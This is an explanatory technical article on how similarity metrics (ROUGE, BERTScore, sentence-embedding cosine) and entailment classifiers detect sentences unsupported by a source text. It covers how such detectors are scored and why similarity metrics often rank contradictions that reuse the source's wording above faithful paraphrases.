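# Similarity metrics and entailment classifiers as detectors of ungrounded sentences

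## What an ungrounded sentence is and how detectors are scored

Language models write a lot of text that should be supported by a source. A summary should be supported by the article it shortens, and a search assistant's answer should be supported by the passages the system fetched before answering, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). But models sometimes add details or reverse findings, and the faulty sentences usually read as smoothly as those around them. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and they have built automatic detectors that compare the generated text with its source and flag unsupported sentences.

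Two kinds of detector use little enough compute to run on every answer. A similarity metric measures how alike a sentence and its source are, either from the words they share or from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text. An entailment classifier, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes both texts as input and estimates whether the sentence follows from the source. Similarity metrics work because a sentence that resembles its source is often supported by it, but a sentence can also closely resemble its source and mean the opposite.

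### Grounding and truth

A sentence is grounded if its source supports it. Otherwise it is ungrounded, even if the source doesn't contradict it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test: a sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would, with some chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s". The reader may draw inferences. For example, "George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out" is attributable to a source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date. But the sentence must have a complete meaning. A reader can't apply the test to "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time is meant, so a system that scores sentences in isolation can go wrong because it lacks this context.

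A sentence is tested only against its source, whether or not it is true in the world. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, gives the example that "water is odorless" is a hallucination if the passage says water has a smell. Similarly, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) told annotators of its question-answering benchmark, TRIVIA+, to mark a plainly false claim as supported whenever the article backs it. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the same strict standard because judging truth depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, while checking a sentence against a fixed text is a better-defined task.

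In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) raised the reasonable objection that background knowledge is acceptable in a summary if it is correct and makes the summary better. For example, one of their models supplied the right year, 2016, for a London mayoral election that the article left undated. In their data, though, over 90% of the material that the models added from outside the document was wrong. The share of correct additions is presumably higher with newer models.

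Scoring a grounding detector against labels for factual correctness can make it look faulty. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then ran an entailment classifier that treated a short reference answer as the source. At a cut-off of 0.5, more than 98% of the classifier's errors were false alarms, because it flagged whatever the reference did not contain, including correct elaborations. This makes it an unreliable test of factual correctness in this setting, but doesn't show that it misjudged grounding, which the human labels did not measure.

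### Contradictions and unsupported additions

Valjakka and colleagues write R ⊨ c when a reference R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. A claim is ungrounded if R ⊨ c does not hold. Ungrounded claims include contradictions, where R ⊨ ¬c holds, and unsupported additions, which R neither establishes nor rules out.

Take an invented source: "The drug reduced headaches but did not reduce nausea." Three candidate sentences stand in three different relations to it.

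| Candidate sentence | Relation to the source | NLI label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug had fewer headaches | Supported | Entailment | Grounded |
| The drug reduced nausea but did not reduce headaches | Contradicted | Contradiction | Ungrounded |
| The drug reduced headaches in children | Neither stated nor ruled out | Neutral | Ungrounded |

The contradiction uses exactly the source's words, with two of them swapped. The addition is the source's first four words followed by "in children". This may well be true, but the source does not mention who took the drug. The paraphrase is the only grounded sentence of the three, yet it shares the fewest words with the source.

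The NLI labels come from a task in which people judge a hypothesis (here the generated sentence) against a premise (here the source). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,000 such pairs. They showed workers a photo caption and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The definitions have changed little since then. Under the annotation guidelines in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), "neutral" still applies only when the premise does not give enough information to decide. For grounding, neutral and contradiction both count as failures, and Honovich and colleagues merged them in this way when they brought 11 datasets into one format.

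The three entailment labels don't fit every case neatly. A sentence that puts the sinking of a boat in the Pacific contradicts one that puts it in the Atlantic only if both describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues, who give this example, used photo captions partly to limit this ambiguity. The reversed drug sentence likewise contradicts the source only if both concern the same drug and the same findings, as any reader of a summary would assume. "Neutral" also covers more than one kind of case. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) distinguishes cases where an annotator finds no strong reason for either verdict from cases with strong reasons for both, as could happen when two retrieved passages disagree. Annotators agreed least on this label in the caption data, where Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment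 and 0.77 for contradiction. Some sentences make no claim about the subject, such as a remark that the answer relies on the article. Chen and colleagues counted these as faithful and gave them a separate label, which a three-label classifier lacks.

Other names for the two failures don't always match the division between contradictions and additions. *RAGTruth* (2024), a corpus of annotated RAG output, comes close with "conflict" and "baseless information". The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", as Maynez and colleagues used them, depend on where the material came from. They classed "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because the model built it from words in the article, although the article only failed to confirm it and did not contradict it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compared the error categories of many benchmarks and found that they correspond many-to-many,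 so a result for "intrinsic" errors may not hold for contradictions.

The division between baseless and conflicting text matters because a detector can do well on one and miss most of the other. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a model to recover masked words of an answer from the source, with cosine similarity as its measure of confidence, and flagged the words it could not recover. On the RAGTruth corpus, it caught 76% of evident baseless text and 83% of subtle baseless text, but only 16% of evident conflicts and 18% of subtle ones. The overall figure for question answering was still 83%, because that part of the data holds about twelve times as much baseless text as conflicting text.

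### From a pair of texts to a verdict

Similarity metrics and entailment classifiers usually sit inside the same pipeline:

1. Split the answer into sentences, and the source into sentences or passages.
2. Pair each answer sentence with each piece of the source.
3. Score every pair.
4. Keep the best score for each answer sentence, since one supporting piece is enough.
5. Flag the sentence if that score falls short of a cut-off.

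Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) used this arrangement in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* to compare embedding similarity, character overlap and trained consistency models on legal answers. They chose cut-offs on development data separate from the test set.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an entailment classifier compares each sentence of a four-sentence document with each sentence of a three-sentence summary, making twelve pairs. The highest entailment probabilities for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the low score shows that the third sentence is unsupported. When the classifier read the whole document and the whole summary together, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91 and missed the error. The drawback of splitting is that a summary sentence combining facts from two source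 sentences may not be fully supported by either one.

Judging a whole answer requires combining the judgements of its sentences. Laban and colleagues average the sentence scores, which gives 0.67 in their example. Averaging dilutes errors in long texts: nineteen sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would still average 0.93. Chen and colleagues instead use human labels and give the whole answer the label of its worst sentence. In their illustration, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg has the right dates and place but counts as unfaithful because it adds a casualty figure that the source lacks. Because of such choices, Belikova and Rykov treat a detector's score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. Two scores are comparable only if the unit of judgement, the labels, the measure and the mix of examples are similar enough.

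### Measuring a detector

"Positive" here means flagged as ungrounded. A true positive (TP) is an ungrounded sentence that the detector flags, and a false positive (FP) is a grounded sentence that it flags. A false negative (FN) is an ungrounded sentence that it does not flag, and a true negative (TN) is a grounded sentence that it does not flag. Recall is the share of ungrounded sentences that the detector flags, TP/(TP+FN). The false positive rate is the share of grounded sentences that it flags, FP/(FP+TN). Some papers reverse the convention. Laban and colleagues, for example, use "positive" to mean consistent with the source. Similarity scores are high for sentences that look grounded, so they must be reversed before they can be used to flag ungrounded sentences by their high scores.

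Suppose a detector gives each of 100 sentences one of three suspicion scores. Twenty of the sentences are ungrounded.

| Suspicion score | Ungrounded sentences | Grounded sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random ungrounded sentence gets a higher suspicion score than a random grounded one, with ties counting half. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one ungrounded and one grounded sentence. The detector's total over them is 1,184, so its AUROC is 1,184 / 1,600 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

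The other measures depend on the cut-off. Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is much larger, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 80 of these 100 sentences. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports a detector that reached 91.6% accuracy on a set of biographies, 92% of which were ungrounded, while wrongly flagging half of the grounded ones. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of class size by averaging the success rates on the two classes, ½ × [TP/(TP+FN) + TN/(TN+FP)]. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes. For the ungrounded class, F1 is 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN), the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged sentences that are ungrounded. For the grounded class, TN replaces TP in the formula.

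| Sentences flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Score 0.9 only | 70% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Scores 0.9 and 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With the cut-off just below 0.9, the detector looks decent but misses three in ten ungrounded sentences, which may be too many for someone checking medical summaries. The natural measure for such a user is the false positive rate at a fixed recall, often 95%. Here, 95% recall means catching 19 of the 20 ungrounded sentences. To do that, the cut-off has to drop to 0.1, where the detector also flags all 80 grounded sentences, even though its AUROC is 0.74.

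The two figures are compatible because AUROC averages over all pairs of grounded and ungrounded sentences, whereas the false positive rate at high recall depends on the few ungrounded sentences that are hardest to detect. If 10% of ungrounded sentences are scored as less suspicious than every grounded one, the AUROC can be as high as 0.90 while the false positive rate at 95% recall is 100%. When the score measures similarity, contradictions that reuse the source's wording, like the reversed drug sentence, are obvious candidates for that 10%.

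Sinha found something similar on HaluEval, a set of answers that includes hallucinations written by ChatGPT. The suspicion score combined embedding similarity, entailment probability and token matching, and Sinha used known hallucinations to set a cut-off that would catch about 95% of them. Hallucinated answers averaged 0.332 and faithful ones 0.302, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. Reaching the target required a cut-off of 0.060, which also flagged every faithful answer. On artificial errors, made by attaching the answer to a different question, the mismatched answers averaged 0.493 and the faithful ones 0.110, and there were no false alarms.

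The choice of measure can also change which detector scores higher. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues compared SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against fresh answers sampled from a language model, with an LLM judge, a general language model prompted for a verdict. SelfCheckGPT had the higher AUROC (0.795 against 0.766), but the judge had the higher F1 for the ungrounded class (0.694 against 0.675). Any bias in the F1 comparison favours SelfCheckGPT, because they chose its cut-off to maximise F1. The judge gives only a yes or a no, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, and users cannot lower a cut-off to reach 95% recall. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a version of SelfCheckGPT flagged nearly everything, reaching 94% recall with an accuracy of 36% and an AUROC of 0.584.

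## What token overlap and soft word matching miss

The simplest similarity metrics count the words a sentence shares with its source. Most were designed to compare a machine translation or summary with a human-written one, called the reference. Grounding detectors use the source as the reference.

### Counting shared words

Suppose the sentence has m words, the source has k, and they share c, where a repeated word counts as many times as it appears in the text with fewer copies of it. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. A common subsequence is a list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps. Precision and recall here refer to words rather than flagged sentences. Precision is c/m, the share of the sentence's words that the source contains, and recall is c/k, the share of the source's words that the sentence contains.

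| Metric | Formula | Directional? |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram precision | c / m | Yes |
| Jaccard | distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either | No |
| Token F1 | 2c / (m + k) | No |
| ROUGE-N | shared n-grams / n-grams in the source | Yes |
| ROUGE-L | length of the longest common subsequence / k | Yes |
| Character n-gram containment | the sentence's character n-grams that occur in the source / all its character n-grams | Yes |

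Grounding is directional, since the source must support the sentence but the sentence need not cover the source. The recall form of ROUGE above, given in *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), measures the wrong direction because it divides by the length of the source. Most summarization studies instead report F1, according to *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020). F1 is symmetric, so it stays the same when the two texts trade places. Both forms penalize short texts. A 20-word sentence copied from a 500-word article has a unigram precision of 1.0, but a recall of 0.04 and an F1 of 0.08. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (Agarwal, 2024) uses the ROUGE-L F-measure between a text and its whole document as a baseline, so a low score there may partly reflect length.

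The source in the drug example is "The drug reduced headaches but did not reduce nausea." The directional scores below are all precision scores.

| Metric | Contradiction (findings swapped) | Addition ("in children") | Faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram precision | 9/9 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Jaccard | 9/9 = 1.00 | 4/11 = 0.36 | 3/13 = 0.23 |
| Token F1 | 18/18 = 1.00 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 6/16 = 0.38 |
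| ROUGE-2 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 7/9 = 0.78 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Character trigram containment | 47/50 = 0.94 | 25/36 = 0.69 | 15/41 = 0.37 |

Every metric ranks the contradiction first and the paraphrase last, which is the reverse of what a detector should do. The paraphrase shares only "the", "drug" and "headaches" with the source.

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L account for word order, but this helps little. Swapping "headaches" and "nausea" leaves five of the eight word pairs intact and a common subsequence of seven words out of nine. Longer n-grams penalize reordering more, but they also penalize rewording more. With three-word sequences, the contradiction's score falls to 3/7 and the paraphrase's to zero. Swapping long clauses lowers the score even less than swapping single words. If "A because B" becomes "B because A" and each clause has ten words, 18 of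 the 20 word pairs survive, even though cause and effect are reversed.

### Small edits and faithful rewording

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tests for this reversed ranking. Each metric scores two candidates against an anchor text. One is a paraphrase worded as differently as possible, and the other is a near-copy with one error. A good metric should score the paraphrase higher. The errors include an added or removed negation, a random number or name, a wrong pronoun, an added noun and dropped words. Two of the paper's examples appear below, with a third from the PAWS dataset. The fractions are unigram precision.

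| Anchor | False version | Faithful version |
|---|---|---|
| Trade "has increased to more than $100 billion a year" | "$814 billion": 10/11 | "one hundred billion dollars": 10/13 |
| "Emerging economies will remain weak" | "won't" for "will": 4/5 | "markets" for "economies": 4/5 |
| "Flights from New York to Florida" | "Flights from Florida to New York": 6/6 | "Flights to Florida from NYC": 4/5 |

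In the second row the scores are equal because each version replaces one word, and a word count gives "will" and "economies" the same weight. Across the whole test, two overlap metrics (BLEU and ROUGE) and two embedding-based metrics (BERTScore and MoverScore) performed at or below chance. This is a stress test, so it doesn't measure how often the metrics fail on ordinary output. Chen and Eger acknowledge that BERTScore's accuracy was mostly above 95% on a machine-translation test with differently chosen pairs.

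Precision is especially poor at catching deletions because it depends only on the words that remain. Removing "not" from the drug source gives "The drug reduced headaches but did reduce nausea", and all eight words are still in the source. The same happens when "Early results suggest that the drug reduces nausea" loses its first four words. Recall would fall in both cases, but it also falls whenever a summary legitimately leaves something out.

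Longer texts dilute an error further. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked people to insert a single error into each of several news summaries, producing 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. In one 44-word summary, an annotator changed "homegrown" players to "foreign" players, which can lower unigram precision by at most 1/44. Another annotator raised the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million. The article contained the number 250 as the weight of another haul in kilograms, so a count of the words and numbers the summary shares with the whole article would not change.

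Ma and colleagues also distinguished between consistent and discriminative metrics. A metric is consistent if its score falls when someone inserts an error, and discriminative if it separates faithful summaries from unfaithful ones across different articles. The most consistent metrics in their test tended to discriminate poorly. Token overlap could well follow the same pattern, because a wrong number lowers the score slightly, while the choice between copying and rephrasing changes it much more.

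### How PAWS holds the words constant

The PAWS dataset isolates the effect of word order by using sentence pairs that have nearly the same words but often differ in meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it because existing datasets had few such pairs. Of 400,000 question pairs from Quora, only about 1,000 had identical words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. Ordinary questions with the same words therefore usually mean the same thing, which helps explain why overlap often works.

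They produced the difficult pairs in four steps:

1. A tagger labelled each word's part of speech and marked the names of people, places and organizations. The labels formed a template.
2. A search filled the template with the sentence's own words, using each once, while a language model scored the results for fluency. Two place names could trade slots, for example, but a place could not take a verb's slot.
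3. The researchers kept the best new sentence only if the language model found it nearly as probable as the original. About 3% of candidates survived.
4. Annotators corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning. Only pairs on which at least four agreed went into the main dataset.

Swapping words turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Most swaps changed the meaning, so 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. To balance these with paraphrases, the researchers translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, keeping only versions with very similar word counts. About 95% of the resulting pairs were paraphrases. The complete dataset has 108,463 pairs.

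A swapped sentence contains the same words as the original, so its unigram precision is always 1.0, and no cut-off on that score can separate swaps that preserve meaning from those that reverse it. A classifier that takes both sentences as input can learn the difference, but it needs suitable examples. BERT, a neural network that processes text, reached only 33% accuracy on PAWS after training on ordinary Quora pairs, and 85% once the training data included about 12,000 PAWS pairs. A model that used only word counts did not learn the task even with those examples.

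PAWS labels whether two sentences are paraphrases, which is not quite the same as whether one is grounded in the other. A sentence that repeats only half of its source is grounded but is not a paraphrase. Honovich and colleagues still included PAWS in their grounding benchmark because its non-paraphrases usually contradict the sentence they are paired with.

### Matching words by meaning: BERTScore

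BERTScore was an attempt to stop penalizing synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". Overlap metrics prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares only one word with the reference. BERTScore replaces exact matching with a softer comparison:

1. Split each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
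2. Run each text separately through an encoder such as BERT, which assigns a vector to every token.
3. Compute the cosine between each token in one text and each token in the other. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
4. Match each token to the token in the other text with which it has the highest cosine.
5. Average these best cosines over the sentence's tokens to get precision, and over the source's tokens to get recall. F1 combines the two as usual.

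For a sentence s and source P, precision is (1/m) Σ max cos(t, u), where the sum runs over the m tokens t in s and the maximum over all tokens u in P. This is called greedy matching because it pairs each token in s with the most similar token in P, regardless of the other pairs. Several tokens in s may match the same token in P, and the matches need not follow the order of P.

Each token's vector depends on the surrounding words, so "headaches" gets somewhat different vectors in "reduced headaches" and "did not reduce headaches". In the swapped drug sentence, the error can affect BERTScore only through such differences. Every word in that sentence also appears in the source, and its vector still largely reflects the word itself, so the cosines remain high. BERTScore doesn't check whether "reduced" applies to "headaches" in both texts.

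Adding a negation leaves one token without a close match, but averaging over all the tokens reduces its effect on the score. In a hypothetical negated sentence where nine tokens match at 0.97 and "not" matches at 0.60, precision would be 0.93. A faithful paraphrase whose tokens all match at 0.88 would score lower. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes two tests of BERTScore and similar metrics. In one, 20 equivalent and negated sentence pairs received high similarity scores. In the other, scores fell after other kinds of edit but stayed relatively high after negation. The encoder may be partly responsible, since in an earlier experiment BERT filled in the same category word whether or not the sentence contained a negation.

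Two optional adjustments don't solve this. The first weights each token by its inverse document frequency, −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so that rare words count for more. Since "not" is common, this weighting probably makes the score even less sensitive to negation. The second rescales a score R to (R − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. This spreads scores over a more readable range without changing their order.

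Context makes BERTScore better than word counting. On the Quora part of PAWS, BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.69 for identifying paraphrases, compared with 0.54 for ROUGE-L, although both did better on ordinary Quora pairs.

### The first correlations with human judgments

Maynez and colleagues made an influential early comparison of similarity metrics with entailment. They sampled 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by its journalist. Three annotators marked unsupported words in the journalist's summary and in those of four models. The researchers then computed the Spearman correlation between each metric and the faithfulness judgments, which is 1 when two rankings are in identical order and 0 when they are unrelated. ROUGE-1 reached 0.197, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L 0.162 each, and BERTScore 0.190, while an entailment classifier reached 0.431.

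ROUGE and BERTScore compared each summary with the journalist's summary, while the classifier compared it with the article, so these results don't show that entailment beats similarity to the source. Resembling the journalists' summaries was weak evidence of faithfulness, because 76.9% of them contained something that the article did not support. One model's summary stated that a nonexistent "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor of London, yet its ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 was higher than every tested system's average.

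Koto and colleagues later scored the 2,000 model summaries against the articles themselves. In one version, they compared each summary sentence with every article sentence and averaged the two or three best scores.

| Metric | Summary compared with | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Journalist's summary | 0.199 |
| ROUGE-1 | Whole article | −0.028 |
| ROUGE-1 | Best-matching article sentences | 0.361 |
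| BERTScore, recommended encoder and layer | Best-matching article sentences | 0.179 |
| BERTScore, selected encoder and layer | Best-matching article sentences | 0.474 |
| Entailment (Maynez and colleagues) | Whole article | 0.431 |

Comparing the summary with the right part of the article removes much of the gap between ROUGE-1 and entailment. The best BERTScore result exceeds the entailment result, but it is probably optimistic, since Koto and colleagues searched 19 models and their layers for the best setting on the same summaries. The entailment classifier was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on sentence pairs but applied here to whole articles.

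*FEQA* (2020), another early study, found less support for both approaches. Entailment scores had no significant correlation with faithfulness in most of its comparisons, and every metric did worse on XSum than on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, which copy more from their articles. Koto and colleagues questioned the study's data because its researchers filtered the summaries by hand and reported no quality controls on the annotation.

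Copying may account for some of the difference between the two datasets. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that models that copied more also scored higher on automatic faithfulness metrics, so a high score could reflect either more copying or better rewriting. This problem especially affects overlap metrics because a copied sentence is usually faithful and always overlaps with its source. Such a metric can work well on a system that mostly copies but fail on one that rephrases.

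## What a sentence embedding keeps and what its cosine loses

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. A sentence embedding represents a whole text as one vector, and the embedding cosine compares two such vectors. A system can embed a million source passages in advance, store the vectors and compare a new sentence with all of them almost instantly. Retrieval systems already do this, so using the cosine as a grounding score takes almost no extra computation. But the same few hundred or few thousand numbers have to encode the text's topic, style and claims.

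### From tokens to one vector

A bi-encoder runs the source and the generated sentence through a network separately, so neither text affects the other's vector. The score takes four steps:

1. Compute a vector for each token, as BERTScore does.
2. Pool the token vectors into one. Mean pooling averages them. Other models keep only the vector of the last token, or of a special marker token that stands for the whole text.
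3. Divide the result by its length, so that every text becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1.
4. Multiply the two texts' vectors number by number and add up the products. For vectors of length 1, this sum is the cosine.

Mean pooling can dilute a small edit. In a 40-token sentence, replacing one token moves the average by a fortieth of the change in that token's vector, plus any effect from changes in the other tokens' vectors. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, chose a model with last-token pooling for this reason. But that model gave texts with one false fact an average cosine of 0.99 with the originals, so dilution can't fully explain why the cosine stays high.

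### What contrastive training rewards

In many language models, most word vectors lie in a narrow cone, which makes their cosines uninformative, as Nastase and Merlo (2025) note in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*. Developers of embedding models therefore add contrastive training. Each example has an anchor A and a positive P, a text that should end up close to the anchor. Other texts in the batch serve as negatives. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

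L = −log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine and the sum runs over every candidate D, meaning P and all the negatives. The temperature τ is a small constant, such as 0.05. The loss is near zero when A is much closer to P than to anything else in the batch.

What the network learns depends heavily on the negatives. Suppose the source sentence about the drug has a cosine of 0.80 with a faithful paraphrase and 0.20 with each of 1,000 unrelated sentences. With τ = 0.05, the loss is only 0.006, so the network can learn almost nothing more from this example. If the batch also contains the reversed sentence, at a cosine of 0.95, the loss rises to 3.05. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the sum, and the reversed sentence's share is 95%. But a random batch will almost never contain such a sentence.

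Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that with very many negatives this loss favours two properties. For an encoder f, they measured them as follows, with lower values being better:

- **Alignment:** E‖f(x) − f(y)‖², the average squared distance between the two texts of a positive pair.
- **Uniformity:** log E exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), taken over random pairs. It falls as texts spread out over the sphere.

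For unit-length embeddings, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so two texts with a cosine of 0.96 have a squared distance of only 0.08. A sentence and its negation rarely appear as either a positive pair or a random pair in training, so neither term of the contrastive loss does much to separate them. The vectors reflect whether a source supports a sentence only if the training data include pairs that differ in this respect.

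Most training data for sentence embeddings don't require the network to work out exactly what a text asserts. Developers often take positive pairs from texts that occur together, such as a question and its answer or a title and its article. The texts in a pair share a topic and a use, which can be enough for the network to learn to match them. This usually helps search, since someone asking whether a drug reduces nausea also wants the trials that found it did not.

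The standard similarity ratings have the same bias. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale that human raters used for STSB, a benchmark of sentence pairs. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. A summary that gives the wrong dose could reasonably receive that score, so an encoder can do well on the benchmark and still be poor at detecting ungrounded sentences.

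### Small edits that change the meaning

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that the scores of their best single embedding model had a correlation of 0.819 with experts' ratings of 100 sentence pairs. But they also made 20 contradictory pairs by hand, 13 with a negation and 7 with an antonym, and in all six models they tested, both groups had a higher average cosine than 11 pairs that the experts had rated as highly similar. The samples are tiny, and the models predate transformers, the type of network behind BERT and its successors. Blagec and colleagues attribute the antonym result to the way such models learn similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts, as antonyms often do.

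Newer encoders give similar results. Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave a tie. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, on a long sentence announcing that grant funding "may be available" and on two edits of it, "may very well be available" and "may not be available". Adeola had a language model write two versions of each of about 83,000 short texts. One was a faithful rewrite in another style, and the other was a near-copy with a single error, such as a beryllium surface in place of a magnesium one.

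| Test | Encoder | Cosine with faithful version | Cosine with altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blagec and colleagues, negation | Sent2vec | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Blagec and colleagues, antonym | Sent2vec | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Cao, polar bear headline | gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Kersting and colleagues, grant sentence | SONAR | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Adeola, average of 8,327 test texts | F2LLM-v2-80M | 0.83 | 0.99 |

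The grant sentence is the weakest of these examples because it is a single case and its two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since funding that may be available may also not be available. Adeola's comparison is much larger, and the near-copy scored higher in 99.58% of cases, but the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. Length explains part of the gap, but the faithful version still scored 0.12 lower on average in the quarter of rewrites that had grown least, compared with 0.22 lower in the quarter that had grown most.

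Cao's main experiment better shows how often negation causes problems with ordinary sentences. It used STSB pairs, with the first sentence of each negated by the rule-based tool from *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. When human raters had rated the original pair between 0.8 and 1, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases, averaged over the encoders. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the two were about equally likely to score higher. In effect, these encoders score a negated sentence like a roughly equivalent one.

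Encoders differ widely. On SemAntoNeg, a harder test with three candidates that mix negations and antonyms, Cao's eight general-purpose encoders averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A larger encoder built on a language model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82%. But newer or larger encoders are not always more accurate. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 encoders. The best, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, ranked a consistent statement above a contradictory one 74% of the time, but only 57% when the contradictory statement had nearly the same words as the anchor. It did better than its larger 4B version.

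### Numbers and names

Wrong numbers seem to be even harder to detect than negations. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two possible answers, one giving Alice a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Average accuracy was 54%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest on decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit integers. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller BERT-style encoders averaged 51%.

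This task is harder than many grounding checks, because the cosine has to reflect that 20 is more than 15. To check that a summary repeats its source's figure, a detector only has to register whether the number has changed. *This is not correct!* includes a test closer to this simpler check, measuring how far a score drops when someone damages a translation. With the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, the score dropped twelve times as far for a replaced name as for a replaced number.

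Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, also found that names affect cosine similarity. They replaced the people and countries in film and book summaries with random ones, making 20 versions of each summary. Across 14 encoders, the average cosine between versions of the same summary ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. They consider this sensitivity to names a bias, since the plot stays the same, but it is useful for checking grounding because a summary about the wrong person is ungrounded. However, they changed every name at once, and a single wrong name in a long passage would presumably have a smaller effect.

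Sensitivity to names can also hide other errors. In one of the stories, Alejandro feeds an injured bird. In a second version, written in different words, Jelani feeds it, and in a third, Alejandro eats it. In 13 of the 14 encoders, the third version was closer to the first than the second was. If the first were the source, both of the others would be ungrounded, but a detector that relied on cosine would be more likely to accept the one in which Alejandro eats the bird.

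### Holding word overlap constant

In most of these tests, the faithful version changes many words and the false version changes few. A low score for the faithful version could therefore mean that the encoder does not represent the reversal, or that it represents the reversal but gives more weight to wording. Frias (2026) separated these two possibilities in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*.

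People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of its words. In Frias's data, a natural reversal had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. In 13 of 18 comparisons on pairs like these, cosine similarity ranked every reversal above every faithful restatement, giving an AUROC of zero. Frias then built a balanced set of 80 pairs, with both close and distant wordings of the faithful and opposing versions. With overlap held constant, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across nine encoder set-ups. When reversals and paraphrases both shared most of their words with the original, the two strongest encoders reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90.

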